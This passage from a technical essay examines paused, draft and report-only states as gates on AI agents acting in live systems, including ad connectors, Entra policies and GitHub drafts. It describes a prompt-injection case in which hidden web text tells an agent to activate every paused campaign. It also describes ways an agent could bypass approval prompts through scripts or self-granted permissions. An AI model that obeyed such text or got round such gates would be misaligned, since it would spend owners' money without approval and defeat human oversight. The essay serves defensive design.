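A change can be easy to undo and still take effect immediately. Level 4 includes editable fields. If an agent changes the delivery address on a live order, the parcel may leave before anyone changes it back. Safin and Balta's example of software that matches applicants to public funding has a similar weakness. An agent turns each programme's criteria into a rule and writes it to the database, without anyone approving individual rules. Safin and Balta place this at level 4, yet later describe the risk as "irreversible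 rule generation". Someone could correct a faulty rule, but by then the software might have told eligible people that they did not qualify. With default-off design, the software would not use a new rule until somebody approved it.

### Can an agent take back an email?

Safin and Balta considered write staging for another system and decided against it. In that system, a public organisation receives a steady stream of PDFs, emails and receipts, and an agent works out which unit should handle each item, summarises it and emails it to that unit. They classed sending the email as a reversible, level 4 action and argued that the recipients would correct mistakes. They would have used staging if the agent had written directly to an authoritative case record.

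The design initially had an expert approve every item before the agent sent it. As the classifier became more accurate, the organisation dropped this step and sent an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. This catches errors in low-confidence items, but the agent still sends any document that the classifier assigns to the wrong unit with high confidence.

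When an agent sends a document to the wrong unit, the recipient can forward it to the right one, but they will still know what they read. A misdirected receipt for printer paper wastes only a few minutes, but an agent that misdirects a medical certificate has irreversibly disclosed personal information to the wrong people.

The classification also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Safin and Balta define reversibility as a property of the action, based on how the tool works and what undoing the action would take. Elsewhere they list "dispatching a formal notification" among the things an agent with powerful, often irreversible capabilities might do. An agent could use the same email tool to send a formal notice and an internal receipt, so a single level for the tool hides a large difference between the two. Their claim is reasonable for routine messages between colleagues, but it doesn't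 hold for email in general.

The agent could have saved each email as a draft for somebody to send. But if the organisation received 1,000 items a day and each took two minutes to check, that would take about 33 hours of work a day. Saving only emails that leave the organisation or contain sensitive information as drafts would require less checking, but the agent would need a reliable way to recognise them.

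### Rules that watch without acting

Organisations use Microsoft Entra to manage accounts and sign-ins. Its Conditional Access policies set requirements for signing in under particular conditions. A policy might require everyone who opens the payroll system to use multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to the password. Other policies block certain kinds of sign-in.

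A mistake in a policy can lock out an entire company, including the administrators who would need to fix it. Microsoft recommends excluding "break-glass" accounts, which are kept for emergencies, from policies. But leaving a good policy off is also risky, because an attacker with a stolen password may need nothing else to get in.

Report-only mode is a state in which a rule records what it would have done without doing it. Microsoft introduced it because customers had trouble working out how many people a policy would affect. Each time somebody signs in, Entra evaluates the policy and logs a result but doesn't enforce it. Microsoft's *Analyze Conditional Access Policy Impact* lists four report-only results:

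- **Success:** The person already met the requirements, for example because they had given a second proof earlier.
- **Failure:** The sign-in did not meet a requirement that Entra can check without asking the person, such as whether their laptop meets the organisation's security standards. A policy that blocks the sign-in outright also produces this result.
- **User action required:** The person would have had to do something, such as enter a code.
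- **Not applied:** The sign-in fell outside the policy, perhaps because the policy excludes that person or location.

"User action required" is the hardest result to interpret. Because Entra never prompts for the code, the log shows the same result for an employee who has their phone ready and for one who has never set up a second verification method and would be unable to sign in.

Administrators can view a policy's impact over the past day, week or month. Microsoft's *Conditional Access insights and reporting* also describes a tool that breaks the results down by device, location, application and risk. Suppose an administrator wants to block older sign-in methods, and the log shows that the office scanner uses one every evening to email documents. The administrator can replace the scanner or make an exception before the block takes effect. A month of results would still miss a program that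 signs in once a year to prepare tax forms.

A dry run could confirm that Entra would accept the policy, but it wouldn't find the scanner. Report-only mode is closer to a dark launch because it evaluates real activity.

Like a dark launch, report-only mode can have side effects. If a policy requires a device that meets the organisation's standards, people using Macs, iPhones and Android devices may have to select a security certificate, sometimes repeatedly, even though Entra isn't enforcing the policy. Microsoft suggests excluding those devices from the report-only policy, but then the administrator gets no useful evidence about them. Report-only mode also can't evaluate policies that apply to "user actions".

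A report-only policy doesn't protect anything. Secureframe, which makes compliance software, creates Conditional Access policies in this state to avoid locking people out. Some of its compliance tests then fail until an administrator switches the policies on. The failed tests are a useful reminder, because someone looking at the list of policies could otherwise assume the organisation was already protected.

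### Microsoft's policy-writing agent

The Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for people, applications and other agents that an organisation's policies fail to protect. It runs every 24 hours and, according to Microsoft, works through these steps:

1. It scans all existing policies for gaps and for similar policies that it could combine.
2. It checks its previous suggestions so that it doesn't repeat one.
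3. If it finds something new, it takes account of the administrator's instructions, such as excluding emergency accounts from any policy that requires multifactor authentication.
4. It creates a report-only policy or suggests a change to an existing policy.

Nobody can stop or pause the agent once a run has started. That would be a serious weakness if its new policies took effect immediately, because a run can cover up to 300 users and 150 applications. Starting the policies in report-only mode gives administrators time to deal with a mistake after the run ends.

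Changes to existing policies need different treatment. If a policy is already on, adding a group to it can affect the group's members the next time they sign in. The agent therefore shows the administrator what would change, and the policy stays as it is unless the administrator approves. Advertising accounts have the same problem, since a connector that creates every campaign paused might still let an agent raise the budget of a running campaign.

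For a new policy, the administrator can read the agent's reasoning and the full settings, view a graph of the policy's likely impact, and inspect a sample of the sign-ins behind the graph. According to Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent*, the administrator can activate the policy by pressing "Turn on policy" beside the suggestion or by changing its setting from "Report-only" to "On" in the ordinary policy list. They can also edit or delete the policy, mark the suggestion as reviewed, or hide it for 14 days. If the policy covers everyone, they can introduce it group by group while the report-only original keeps collecting data, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* explains.

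Microsoft has made the agent's default stricter. In earlier documentation, the agent could create report-only policies without approval unless an administrator required it. In a later version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, the agent can't create even a report-only policy by default. An administrator must approve the suggestion before the policy exists, then decide separately whether to turn it on. Administrators can still allow the agent to create report-only policies without approval.

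Requiring approval before creation keeps unwanted policies out of the list and prevents a new policy from causing certificate prompts before anyone has looked at it. It also delays evidence about the policy's effects. If an administrator reviews suggestions every Monday and the agent finds a gap on Tuesday, a policy created automatically would have almost a week of results by the next review, whereas one that needed approval would only start producing results that Monday. The suggestion still includes some information about the policy's likely impact.

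The agent's permissions support this design. All but one only let it read information, and the exception is Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO, where "RO" presumably stands for report-only. Conditional Access policies in general don't have to start in report-only mode. Other programs can have broader permissions, and Microsoft's sample code for its general API creates a policy that is already enabled.

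### Code waiting for a person

Entra can determine how a policy would affect a sign-in without enforcing the policy. It is harder to find out what a new program would do without running it, and running it can cause harm.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can write code on a branch, a separate line of changes, and open a draft pull request, which proposes merging those changes into the main version of a project. GitHub prevents the agent from marking its own draft as ready for review, approving it or merging it. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes the agent stopping earlier, after putting its changes on a branch, and leaving the user to decide whether to open a pull request.

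Many repositories also have workflows, automated jobs that can start when somebody proposes a change. They might test the new code or install it on a server, and some can use passwords and other secrets. If workflows started automatically, the agent's code could gain access to those secrets before anybody had read the code. By default, GitHub runs the workflows only after a person presses "Approve and run workflows", and it advises the reviewer to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully.

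A draft pull request therefore involves two separate decisions: whether to let the code run in the repository's workflows, and whether to merge it into the project. A reviewer who wants test results before deciding on the merge has to let the workflows run first, so they should read the code for anything dangerous before they know whether it works. The reviewer has some evidence before then, because by default the agent checks its code for security problems and gets a second opinion from Copilot's code-review tool.

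Waiting for a person to approve workflows slows the work down. If the agent finishes on Friday evening and nobody approves them until Monday, an error that the tests could have found in minutes goes undiscovered all weekend. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that repository administrators could let workflows run without approval. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The code could copy a password to another computer while the pull request is still a draft.

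According to GitHub's documentation, a person must review and merge the agent's drafts. But by late 2026 GitHub had announced that its code-review tool could approve pull requests, so an approval doesn't necessarily mean a person has read the code.

A draft state is a safer default, but it can also disrupt work designed to run unattended. In *Cloud Agents API*, a forum post about the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that its agents had begun opening pull requests as drafts in July 2026, although the user had changed nothing. The agent's usual command for marking them ready had no effect.

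### Workflows, jobs and payments

Automation builders connect online services with little or no programming. The shop's owner could use one to add each new order to a spreadsheet and email the customer. These tools commonly save a new workflow as inactive, so incoming orders don't trigger it. But testing an inactive workflow may still carry out its steps. If the owner tests it with a customer's actual order, the customer may receive an email.

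A Kubernetes job runs a program until it finishes. For example, a job might recalculate every price in the shop's catalogue. If the job's suspend setting is on from the start, Kubernetes stores the job but doesn't run the program. The owner can inspect the job's settings but can't see the prices it would produce. Suspending a job halfway through stops the remaining work but doesn't restore the prices it has already changed. Queueing software also uses this setting to hold jobs until enough machines are free, then starts them automatically, so a suspended job isn't necessarily waiting for a person.

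Customers typically don't receive a request for payment while an invoice is still a draft. If an agent enters $5,000 instead of $50, the owner can correct the figure before the customer sees it. After sending the invoice, the owner may have to issue a formal correction and explain the mistake. Some billing systems finalise certain drafts automatically after a set time, in which case the owner has to find the error before the deadline.

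Card payments can also have two steps. The shop first authorises an amount, which reserves it on the customer's card, and later captures it, which takes the money. An authorised payment is only partly inactive for the customer. If the agent authorises $5,000 by mistake, the shop hasn't taken anything, but the customer may be unable to use that money or credit until the shop cancels the authorisation or it expires.

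### What each inactive state blocks

The table applies when the default restrictions are still in place. "Evidence" means information about what the object would do once live that a reviewer can't learn by reading the object itself.

| Inactive object | What the state blocks | What can still happen | Evidence about the likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused advertising campaign | Showing ads and spending on them | The platform may review the ads | Possibly whether the ads pass review, but not how they perform |
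| Pending case note | Changing the authoritative record | Staff can read and edit the note | None |
| Report-only access policy | Enforcing the rule | Entra logs results; some people may see certificate prompts | Yes, from real sign-ins |
| Draft pull request with waiting workflows | Merging the code and running the repository's workflows | People with access can read the code; the agent's own checks can run | Some, from the agent's checks; more after a person approves the workflows |
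| Inactive automation | Responding to new events | A test may send real messages or change real records | Only from tests |
| Job suspended from the start | Running the program | Queueing software may start it | None |
| Draft invoice | Asking the customer to pay | The billing system may finalise it automatically | None |
| Authorised card payment | Taking the money | The customer may lose access to the reserved amount | Shows that the card issuer approved the amount, not that the amount is correct |

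## Who can switch the object on

A paused campaign starts when the platform receives a valid request to activate it. On both Meta and X, an agent can send that request through the same connector that created the campaign, so without a further barrier, the agent can end the pause itself.

It is easy to miss that the AI can sometimes switch the object on itself. Jon Loomer's *Meta Ads AI Connectors and Claude*, written in spring 2026, assured advertisers that nothing goes live unless they turn it on in Ads Manager, the website where people manage Meta ads by hand. The same paragraph added that Claude can activate things on request, without anyone opening Ads Manager. Search Engine Journal was more careful about Meta's command-line tool, writing that nothing goes live until a developer "(or an AI agent)" sets the status to active.

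### The activation tools

According to Meta's tool list, the ads_activate_entity tool "starts spending budget", and "your AI client asks for confirmation before activation". The client is the application through which a person uses the model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, so Meta is relying on software that another company usually makes. Neither the tool list nor *Get started*, Meta's setup guide from July 2026, describes a way for Meta's server to check that the client asked.

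Some setups have no such client. According to the guide, a program can call the connector directly with an access token, a string of characters that proves the program may act for a user. A developer could write a short program that lets a model choose tools and sends each call straight to Meta, with no confirmation shown to anyone unless the developer added one.

X's connector has two activation tools, activate_campaign and activate_line_item. X promises that no money is spent "until you explicitly activate", but activation by an agent using your token counts as yours. X's setup instructions don't mention a confirmation, so whether one appears depends on the client.

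The authority to activate an object can also outlast the conversation in which somebody granted it. An X token expires after about two hours, but X tells users to always include a permission that lets the client renew the token. If the shop's owner signed in on Friday afternoon, an agent running on a schedule could still activate the campaign on Sunday night.

Meta's description doesn't limit the activation tool to objects that the agent created, so the tool could start a campaign that the shop abandoned last year, or one that belongs to somebody else. Jon Loomer's *AI Connectors Might Put Your Clients at Risk*, written a few weeks after the connector's launch, pointed out that people could choose which businesses Claude could access but not which ad accounts within a business. A freelancer who had ten clients' accounts under one business and wanted help with one client could have given an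 agent the power to start paused campaigns for all ten. The account rules that Meta has since described should help, because an owner can set them for each account.

### Creation without activation

One solution is to let the agent build ad campaigns but not start them. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) recommends that agents that set up campaigns prepare them for approval "with no ability to activate" them.

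X lists no separate permission for activation, so an owner who lets an agent build a campaign also lets it start one. The ads.read permission covers reading and analytics, ads.write covers changes to campaigns and creatives, and a third permission covers uploading media.

The owner may also grant more permissions than they meant to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, requests every permission that X's server advertises unless the user edits a configuration file. Grok's website also fills in a list of permissions, and X tells users to keep only the ones they need.

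Meta's position is less clear. The permissions in its setup guide include ads_management but nothing specific to activation. The account rules might separate creation from activation, since Levitan and Patel write in their announcement that a developer can start an account in a "read-only or approval-required posture" and widen it later. But they don't explain who gives the approval, or whether an owner can block activation while still allowing creation. Until an owner has found and tested such a rule in their own account, they should assume that an agent able to create campaigns on Meta can also activate them.

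Since September 2026, developers have also been able to set these rules for many accounts at once through Meta's API. This helps an agency apply the same limits to every client, but a program that can set the rules can presumably also loosen them. If an AI agent could use the credential that controls the rules, it could give itself permission to switch objects on.

Other platforms separate the power to create an object from the power to enable it. Microsoft's policy-writing agent has a permission for creating report-only policies, and GitHub prevents its coding agent from merging its own draft. An advertising platform could offer a permission that covers only paused objects.

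An owner can impose the limit in the client. In an organisation that uses Claude, the owner can set each of a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and according to Anthropic, individual users can't override these settings. For example, the owner could allow Meta's three tools for creating campaigns, ad sets and ads, but block ads_activate_entity.

That might not be enough, because Meta's connector also has a general tool for updating existing objects, and the tool list doesn't show which fields that tool can change. In Meta's command-line tool, an ordinary update command activates a campaign, so the owner should check whether the connector's update tool can do the same. Blocking both tools would be safer, but then the agent couldn't correct a wrong budget in a paused campaign.

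X's documentation describes activate_line_item as the only way to make a paused line item eligible to spend again. Since every new line item starts paused, blocking that tool should prevent a new campaign from spending, even if the agent can activate the campaign itself.

A block in Claude doesn't affect other clients connected to the same account or scripts that call the platform directly. Anthropic says Claude inherits the permissions of the person who connected the account, so giving the agent its own login would help if the platform had a role that could build campaigns but not launch them.

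A connector can also hold the platform's token without sharing it with the agent, and give the agent fewer powers than the token allows. AdKit, whose software connects agents to ad accounts, has a "Draft only" level at which the agent prepares campaigns and a person clicks publish. Until then the drafts stay outside the ad account. AdKit criticises tools that rely only on creating campaigns paused, because a paused campaign is "one status change away from spending". AdKit sells an alternative, but its criticism is fair when the agent itself can change the status. "Draft only" has the same weakness if the agent also has access to Meta's own connector.

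### When the gate is an approval prompt

If the agent can both create and activate an object, only an approval prompt in the client puts a person between the two steps. How much protection the prompt provides depends on the client's settings.

On Anthropic's platform for developers, agents by default ask for approval before using any connector tool, partly so that tools added to a connector later can't run without approval. A developer can change this to "always_allow" for a whole connector, and one of Anthropic's sample configurations does so for GitHub. This setting can become riskier even if the developer changes nothing, because the connector's provider can add tools. If a developer had chosen "always_allow" for Google's advertising connector while it was read-only, an agent could have used the four tools Google added in November 2026 to change the account without asking.

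The user's choice of mode can also matter. In *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, Hartherz warns that "Needs approval" amounts to permission in Auto Mode. Anyone relying on that setting should check what it does in every mode their staff use.

The shop's owner could remove the gate by making a reasonable choice. On Monday, after correcting the budget, the owner asks the agent to launch the campaign. The launch requires 17 activations, and after the third prompt the owner chooses "Always allow". This does no harm on Monday, because the owner has just reviewed the campaign and wants all of it running. But the choice also lets the agent build and activate the next campaign without asking anyone. This problem is separate from how attentively people answer prompts, because no prompt would appear.

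Meta built its command-line tool to run without showing its prompts, including in what Holstein and colleagues call pipelines, automated sequences that usually run with nobody watching. According to Meta's *Command Reference*, one option for this, `--force`, skips the confirmation before the tool deletes a campaign and everything in it.

The tool can read its access token from an environment variable, a setting available to programs running in the same session. An agent that can run commands in that session can therefore launch ads with the developer's authority. The coding assistant running the agent might ask the person before each command, but that prompt could be hard to interpret. For example, if the agent has put the activation commands in a script, the person may see only a request to run launch.sh.

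Letting a script enable campaigns unattended is useful to an agency that wants 200 of them to start at midnight. A person has to review them before the script runs, because the script can enable paused campaigns that no one has checked.

### A draft the agent can confirm

The unofficial connector mcp-microsoft-ads, which manages accounts on Microsoft's advertising platform, is unusually frank about this problem. Glama's *mcp-microsoft-ads*, a directory page that includes the project's own description, explains that every tool for changing an account is off until the operator turns on a setting. After that, each change takes two calls:

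1. The agent calls a tool such as the one for creating a campaign. The tool changes nothing in the account, and returns a preview of the change with an identifying number for the draft.
2. The agent, or whoever is using the client, calls confirm_and_apply with that number. The connector then makes the change.

The project warns that these steps are "not human-approval access control". The server lets the client that created a draft confirm it immediately, without a person being involved. Anyone who wants a person to review every change has to arrange that separately, for example by letting only a person's client confirm drafts.

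The two steps are meant to catch accidental errors made in a single call. The project's examples are a typo in a bid, a copy-and-paste mistake and a call to the wrong tool. If an agent meant to pause a campaign but called the tool that permanently deletes it, the preview would describe a deletion, and the agent could abandon the draft. With only one step, the call would delete the campaign immediately.

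A preview is less useful when the agent has misunderstood something, because the agent may check the preview against the same misunderstanding. In the shop's case, an agent that believed 5,000 was the right budget would see 5,000 in the preview and could well confirm it. The connector would probably stop this error anyway, because it rejects daily budgets above a ceiling, which is 1,000 in the account's currency by default. It checks the ceiling when the agent creates the draft and again when the agent confirms it, but a mistaken budget of 500 would pass both checks.

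The apply_recommendation tool carries out changes that Microsoft's platform recommends for an account. Its preview shows the recommendation's identifying number but not the change itself, so the connector can't check the cost against its ceilings, and a person asked to confirm the change would have to look up the recommendation elsewhere. The project keeps this tool behind a second setting, so turning on ordinary changes does not turn it on.

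### Four strengths of gate

An agent can start a campaign that nobody has agreed to start in at least three ways:

- **A slip** is an error in a single call. For example, the agent sends ACTIVE when creating a campaign that it had planned to leave paused.
- **A misread instruction** leads the agent to do the wrong thing deliberately. The owner writes "get the spring campaign ready for Monday", and the agent launches it.
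- **Misleading text** can turn the agent against the owner's wishes. A web page that the agent reads while researching competitors might contain a hidden instruction to activate every paused campaign. This is called prompt injection.

The table shows which of four gates prevent the campaign from going live in each case, assuming the agent cannot bypass them.

| Gate | Slip | Misread instruction | Misleading text |
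|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not reliably |
| A separate activation call | Usually | No | No |
| A confirmation in the client | Yes, if the prompt appears and the person reads it | Yes, on the same conditions | Often, on the same conditions |
| Activation authority held only under a person's own credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the text also misleads the person |

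**An instruction** such as "never activate anything" is easy to add and makes a misreading less likely. But it works only if the agent follows it correctly every time, and a hidden instruction in a web page can contradict it. Brinsa makes the same distinction about spending, calling an instruction to stay within budget "a request" and a cap enforced by the platform "a control".

**A separate activation call** prevents a wrong status in a creation request from doing damage. The agent could still make a mistake in the activation call, such as starting the wrong campaign. An agent that has misread its instructions or is following hidden text will make the second call just as it made the first.

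**A confirmation in the client** leaves the decision to someone who knows what they asked for. An owner who wanted a campaign prepared for Monday should be surprised by a request on Friday to activate it. Only the person can approve the request, but hidden text might influence how the agent explains it, so the person should rely on the tool name and the values in the call. A misled agent might also look for a way to activate the object without a confirmation prompt, such as running a script.

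**Activation authority held only under a person's own credentials** is the strongest of the four because the platform refuses the agent's request, whatever led the agent to make it. This protection depends on the agent being unable to use the credential. Requiring a person's credentials is not enough, since the agent in X's connector already works with a token from the user who signed in. An agent also holds activation authority if it can control a browser in which the owner is signed in to Ads Manager, or read the owner's token from a file. Giving the credential to someone other than the person who instructed the agent would add separation of duties.

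Meta's general guide to its MCP connectors, dated June 2026, warns that an agent can call anything its permissions allow, including in response to malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. The guide advises against giving write permissions to agents that process untrusted content.

That advice is sound but hard to follow in advertising. Meta's tool list includes a search of its public Ad Library for researching competitors, and the results contain text written by strangers. An agent that uses this search and also builds campaigns does what Meta advises against, with tools from the same connector. The owner could use one agent with read-only access for research and another to build campaigns, though hidden instructions might still reach the builder through the researcher's notes. It would be safer if the builder also couldn't switch campaigns on, because an instruction to launch everything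 would then fail.

### Brinsa's test

At a panel, Elizabeth Harden of the advertising agency WPP Media argued that people should be involved in every task. She described an arrangement in which one agent builds campaigns, a second handles governance, and a person who understands the campaign's objectives gives final approval. Brinsa, responding to the panel in November 2026, proposed testing this arrangement by asking whether the campaign can go live before that person approves it.

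If the AI can switch on the object it created, the approval step is only a policy, however conscientious the staff are. Brinsa argues that for approval to be meaningful, the system must block a campaign from being activated until an authorised reviewer has accepted its actual configuration, and must require new approval after any material change.

A person still needs to enable the campaign when a second agent checks the first one's work. The second agent might usefully notice that a $5,000 budget is odd for a small shop, but both agents could misread the objective in the same way. Brinsa recommends finding out which errors the checking agent is supposed to catch and testing whether it catches them. If the two agents can launch a campaign themselves, it can go live before a person approves it.

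X's connector on its own fails this test because permission to build campaigns also lets an agent activate them. Meta's connector also fails unless an account rule prevents activation. Either setup can pass if the client always requires a person's approval before activation, but only for calls made through that client. AdKit's "Draft only" level passes if the agent has no other access to the account.

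The shop's owner could run the test on Meta without spending anything, because a campaign with no ads has nothing to show. The owner creates an empty campaign, asks the agent to activate it and refuses any prompt that appears. If the status changes to active anyway, the agent doesn't need the owner's approval. If it stays paused, the owner should repeat the test through every other route the agent has, including the command-line tool and any second connector, and again whenever somebody changes the client's settings.

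## What the reviewer checks and what can change afterwards

Even if only the shop's owner can start the campaign, the pause protects the shop only if the owner can recognise a bad campaign and the campaign that starts is the same as the one they checked.

### What a good review shows

A reviewer needs four kinds of information, and each can miss errors that another would reveal.

| What the reviewer needs | In the shop's case | What it can miss |
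|---|---|---|
| The complete configuration | Every setting of the 17 objects, including defaults the agent never mentioned | One wrong value among a hundred right ones |
| The difference from the request | Asked for 50 dollars a day, got 5,000 | Anything the owner forgot to ask for |
| The expected effect | Up to $6,250 of spending in a day, and a forecast of how many people will see the ads | Whether they are the right people |
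| A preview | The ads as they will look on a phone | Who will see them and what they will cost |

The settings the reviewer checks should come from the platform, not from the agent's summary. An agent that confused cents with dollars might report a budget of $50 when the budget set in the account was $5,000. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the same principle to database changes. The person or application that owns the task has to state the expected result, because an agent that worked it out from its own request would only be confirming its own work.

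Coding tools often show a diff, which marks the lines an edit adds or removes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval designs, gives the file-edit prompts in Claude Code as an example. A new campaign has no earlier version, so the owner has to compare it with the request. It helps to write down the important points before looking at the campaign: 50 dollars a day, people within 20 miles, no past customers, and completed sales as the result to count.

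The owner usually has to rely on a forecast to judge the expected effect. Spotify's *Editing your campaign ad set or ad* describes a forecast that updates as the advertiser changes the budget or audience. A forecast is weaker evidence than the results of a report-only policy, which come from real sign-ins. Meta's connector has a preview tool that shows how an ad would appear in a particular place, such as the main feed or a story.

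A wrong budget is easy to spot on a summary screen because it is a single number and the owner already knows what it should be.

A wrong audience is harder to spot. Suppose the owner wanted new customers, but the agent aimed the ads at past customers instead of excluding them. A short summary could show "Past customers" in both cases. The ad set only refers to the custom audience, which is stored separately, and the owner can't learn much from its name about who is on the list. Meta's connector can report an audience's size, status and type, but advertisers upload customer lists in a scrambled form that hides names and addresses, so the owner probably can't read the list. The size may be the best clue. If the shop has had 800 customers and the list contains 40,000 people, something is wrong.

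A wrong tracking setting may leave no visible sign. If an ad set counts people who add a coat to their basket instead of people who buy one, the ads look the same and the reports show plenty of "results". Meta then looks for more people who fill baskets without buying. To catch this, the owner has to open the ad set, check which action it counts, and make a test purchase to confirm that the website reports it.

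### The gap between checking and use

A campaign can also change after a careful review. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which something changes after one step checks it but before a later step relies on that check. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the idea to AI agents and included changes made by outside processes as well as by attackers. In the shop, the agent might rewrite a headline after the owner approved it, a colleague might extend the campaign to another city, or the coat in the ads might sell out.

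In the following case, nobody touches the campaign. One of the four ad sets offers 30 percent off to returning customers.

1. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the owner corrects the budget and reads the settings of all 17 objects. The discount goes to a custom audience called "Returning customers", which has 800 people in it. The owner approves the campaign and asks the agent to launch it at 6 p.m., when the sale opens.
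2. At 2 p.m., a colleague working on a newsletter asks another agent to add 9,000 subscribers to "Returning customers". The agent does so with the connector's tool for adding people to an audience.
3. At 6 p.m., the first agent confirms that the budget is still 50 dollars and that none of the 17 objects has changed. It then activates them.
4. The discount ad can now reach thousands of people who have never bought anything. The owner finds out when they start using the discount.

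Both agents followed their instructions and stayed within their permissions. The first agent checked the campaign again, but only the ad set's reference to the audience, not the audience itself. Meta's connector has a tool that lists the ad sets using an audience, so the second agent could have found the paused campaign if it had looked.

The platforms' own ad reviews don't close this gap. According to Meta's *Best Practices* (March 2024), changing an ad's creative or targeting triggers a new review, but changing its bid, budget or schedule does not. TikTok also lets advertisers change a budget without another review. Someone could therefore raise the shop's budget from 50 dollars back to 5,000 after the owner's approval without triggering a new review on either platform.

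Some requests leave no time for review. One of Meta's sample requests replaces the creative of a rejected ad and sets the ad to active in the same call, so the new version is never paused. An object's status also doesn't always reflect outside changes. In another sample, Meta has blocked a custom audience, but the ad set that uses it still has the status ACTIVE, and the problem appears only in a separate list of warnings.

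The same gap appears in other kinds of agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes research that found it in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) identifies twelve security advisories about a related fault, in which a system carried out an action that did not match the approval. For example, a person might approve a change to ticket 42 and the system change ticket 99 instead.

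### Freezing, binding and checking again

The easiest remedy is to review the campaign and switch it on in the same sitting, which leaves only minutes for anything to change. This doesn't suit a midnight launch, or a business where one person approves campaigns and another launches them.

**Freezing** prevents edits between approval and activation. Spotify does this during its own review, when nobody can edit the campaign, ad set or ad. On Meta, an owner could use the account rules that Levitan and Patel describe to stop agents from changing budgets, campaigns or creative after an approval. But those rules cover a whole ad account, so they would also stop agents from editing every other campaign in it. A colleague could still make changes by hand. A freeze also delays corrections. To correct a spelling mistake, somebody has to lift the freeze, edit the ad and get it approved again. In the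 case above, the freeze would have worked only if it also covered the audience.

**Binding the approval to an exact version** lets people keep editing, but the approval does not cover later edits. Google's *Method* documents this for Google Tag Manager, which manages the tracking code on websites. A request to publish a version can include a fingerprint, a code that must match the one stored with that version. The fingerprint is optional, so a program that omits it does not get this protection.

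*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) ties each approval to a single tool call. When a call needs approval, the system saves it with all its values and runs that copy once the person approves it. The agent can do other work while it waits, but it can't change what the person approved. This would have ensured that the shop's agent activated the right campaign. It would not have caught the larger audience, because the saved call would only identify the campaign to activate.

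Zhang and colleagues also tie approval to the circumstances in which it was given. In their example, an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid, and then the company blocks the vendor. The agent's request hasn't changed, but their system, EffectMatch, no longer accepts the approval. If nothing relevant has changed, EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists everything the database altered, and compares the list with what the approver accepted. If the database has also added a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch reverses both changes.

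On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct change and blocked every incorrect one that the researchers introduced. But somebody has to specify the acceptable result in detail, and the database must be able to hold a change open for inspection. If an advertising platform starts showing ads when it accepts a request, an outside program can't inspect the change first.

**Checking again at activation** works best when the check and the activation happen in a single operation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* places the check at the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. Meta's description of its activation tool mentions no way to attach a condition, such as "only if the budget is still 50 dollars". A script could read the budget and then activate the campaign, but someone could change the budget between the two requests.

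Meta's *Trigger based ad rules*, dated May 2026, describes rules that Meta usually evaluates within a few seconds of a change to an ad object's settings. Such a rule could alert the owner to a budget change during the afternoon, but the alert might come slightly too late if the change and the launch happened together.

### The commit-guard study

A check that blocks an action whenever anything has changed will block many safe actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues measured how well different checks, which they call commit guards, separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

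The tests used sixteen operations from computer administration, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and giving somebody access to a system. In a typical test, an agent reads the current state and proposes an action, but another program changes something before the action takes effect. Some changes make the action unsafe, such as a manager withdrawing approval. Others are harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record.

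Three small language models produced 3,456 proposals, and the researchers replayed the same proposals under every guard. They also ran scripted actions on a PostgreSQL database, where they could force each change to happen at the worst possible moment. The scripted tests gave these results:

| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials |
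|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 45.5% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Whether this object's version has changed | 80% | 0% |
| Whether the conditions that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% |

If a colleague added a harmless note to the shop's campaign, a version guard could void the owner's approval. A guard that instead checked conditions, such as a budget of 50 dollars and the right city, would allow the launch. The percentages don't predict how often a real business would see false blocks, because the researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes.

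The script on Meta would run a check and then take a separate, unguarded action. When the researchers forced a change between the two steps, this arrangement was as unsafe as no check. When changes arrived at random times, it allowed unsafe actions in at most 0.2 percent of attempts. The script would therefore probably be good enough against ordinary accidents, but not against somebody who could choose when to make the change.

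The guards also failed in two other situations, the first of which arose when the agent supplied the version number. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of an object but writes "18" in its request. If somebody then makes a harmful change that creates version 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the action through. Guards that relied on the agent's number allowed unsafe actions in 4.9 percent of replayed decisions. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, while the Qwen and Gemma models made few such mistakes. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably, but the software running the agent can record the version itself, and the replay produced no unsafe actions when it did.

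In the second situation, the researchers deliberately left five dangers, such as an expired approval, out of the declared conditions. The guard that checked conditions let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped three. No guard stopped the other two because the change was in a different table, just as the shop's larger audience did not change the ad set.

One of these two dangers was deleting a file that another job had just started to need. A check for such jobs worked if the job had registered its need before the deletion began, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two overlapped. The researchers prevented the error in all 100 by making both operations wait for the same lock. An advertising platform could similarly make audience edits and campaign launches wait for each other, though this would add some delay.

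An agent may also respond to a block by retrying, which was unsafe every time in these tests. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the object, retried after 48.2 percent of blocks. The rate was 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and its current value. "Budget is now 5,000, approved at 50" is therefore a better error message than "campaign has changed".

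### Reserving one exact effect

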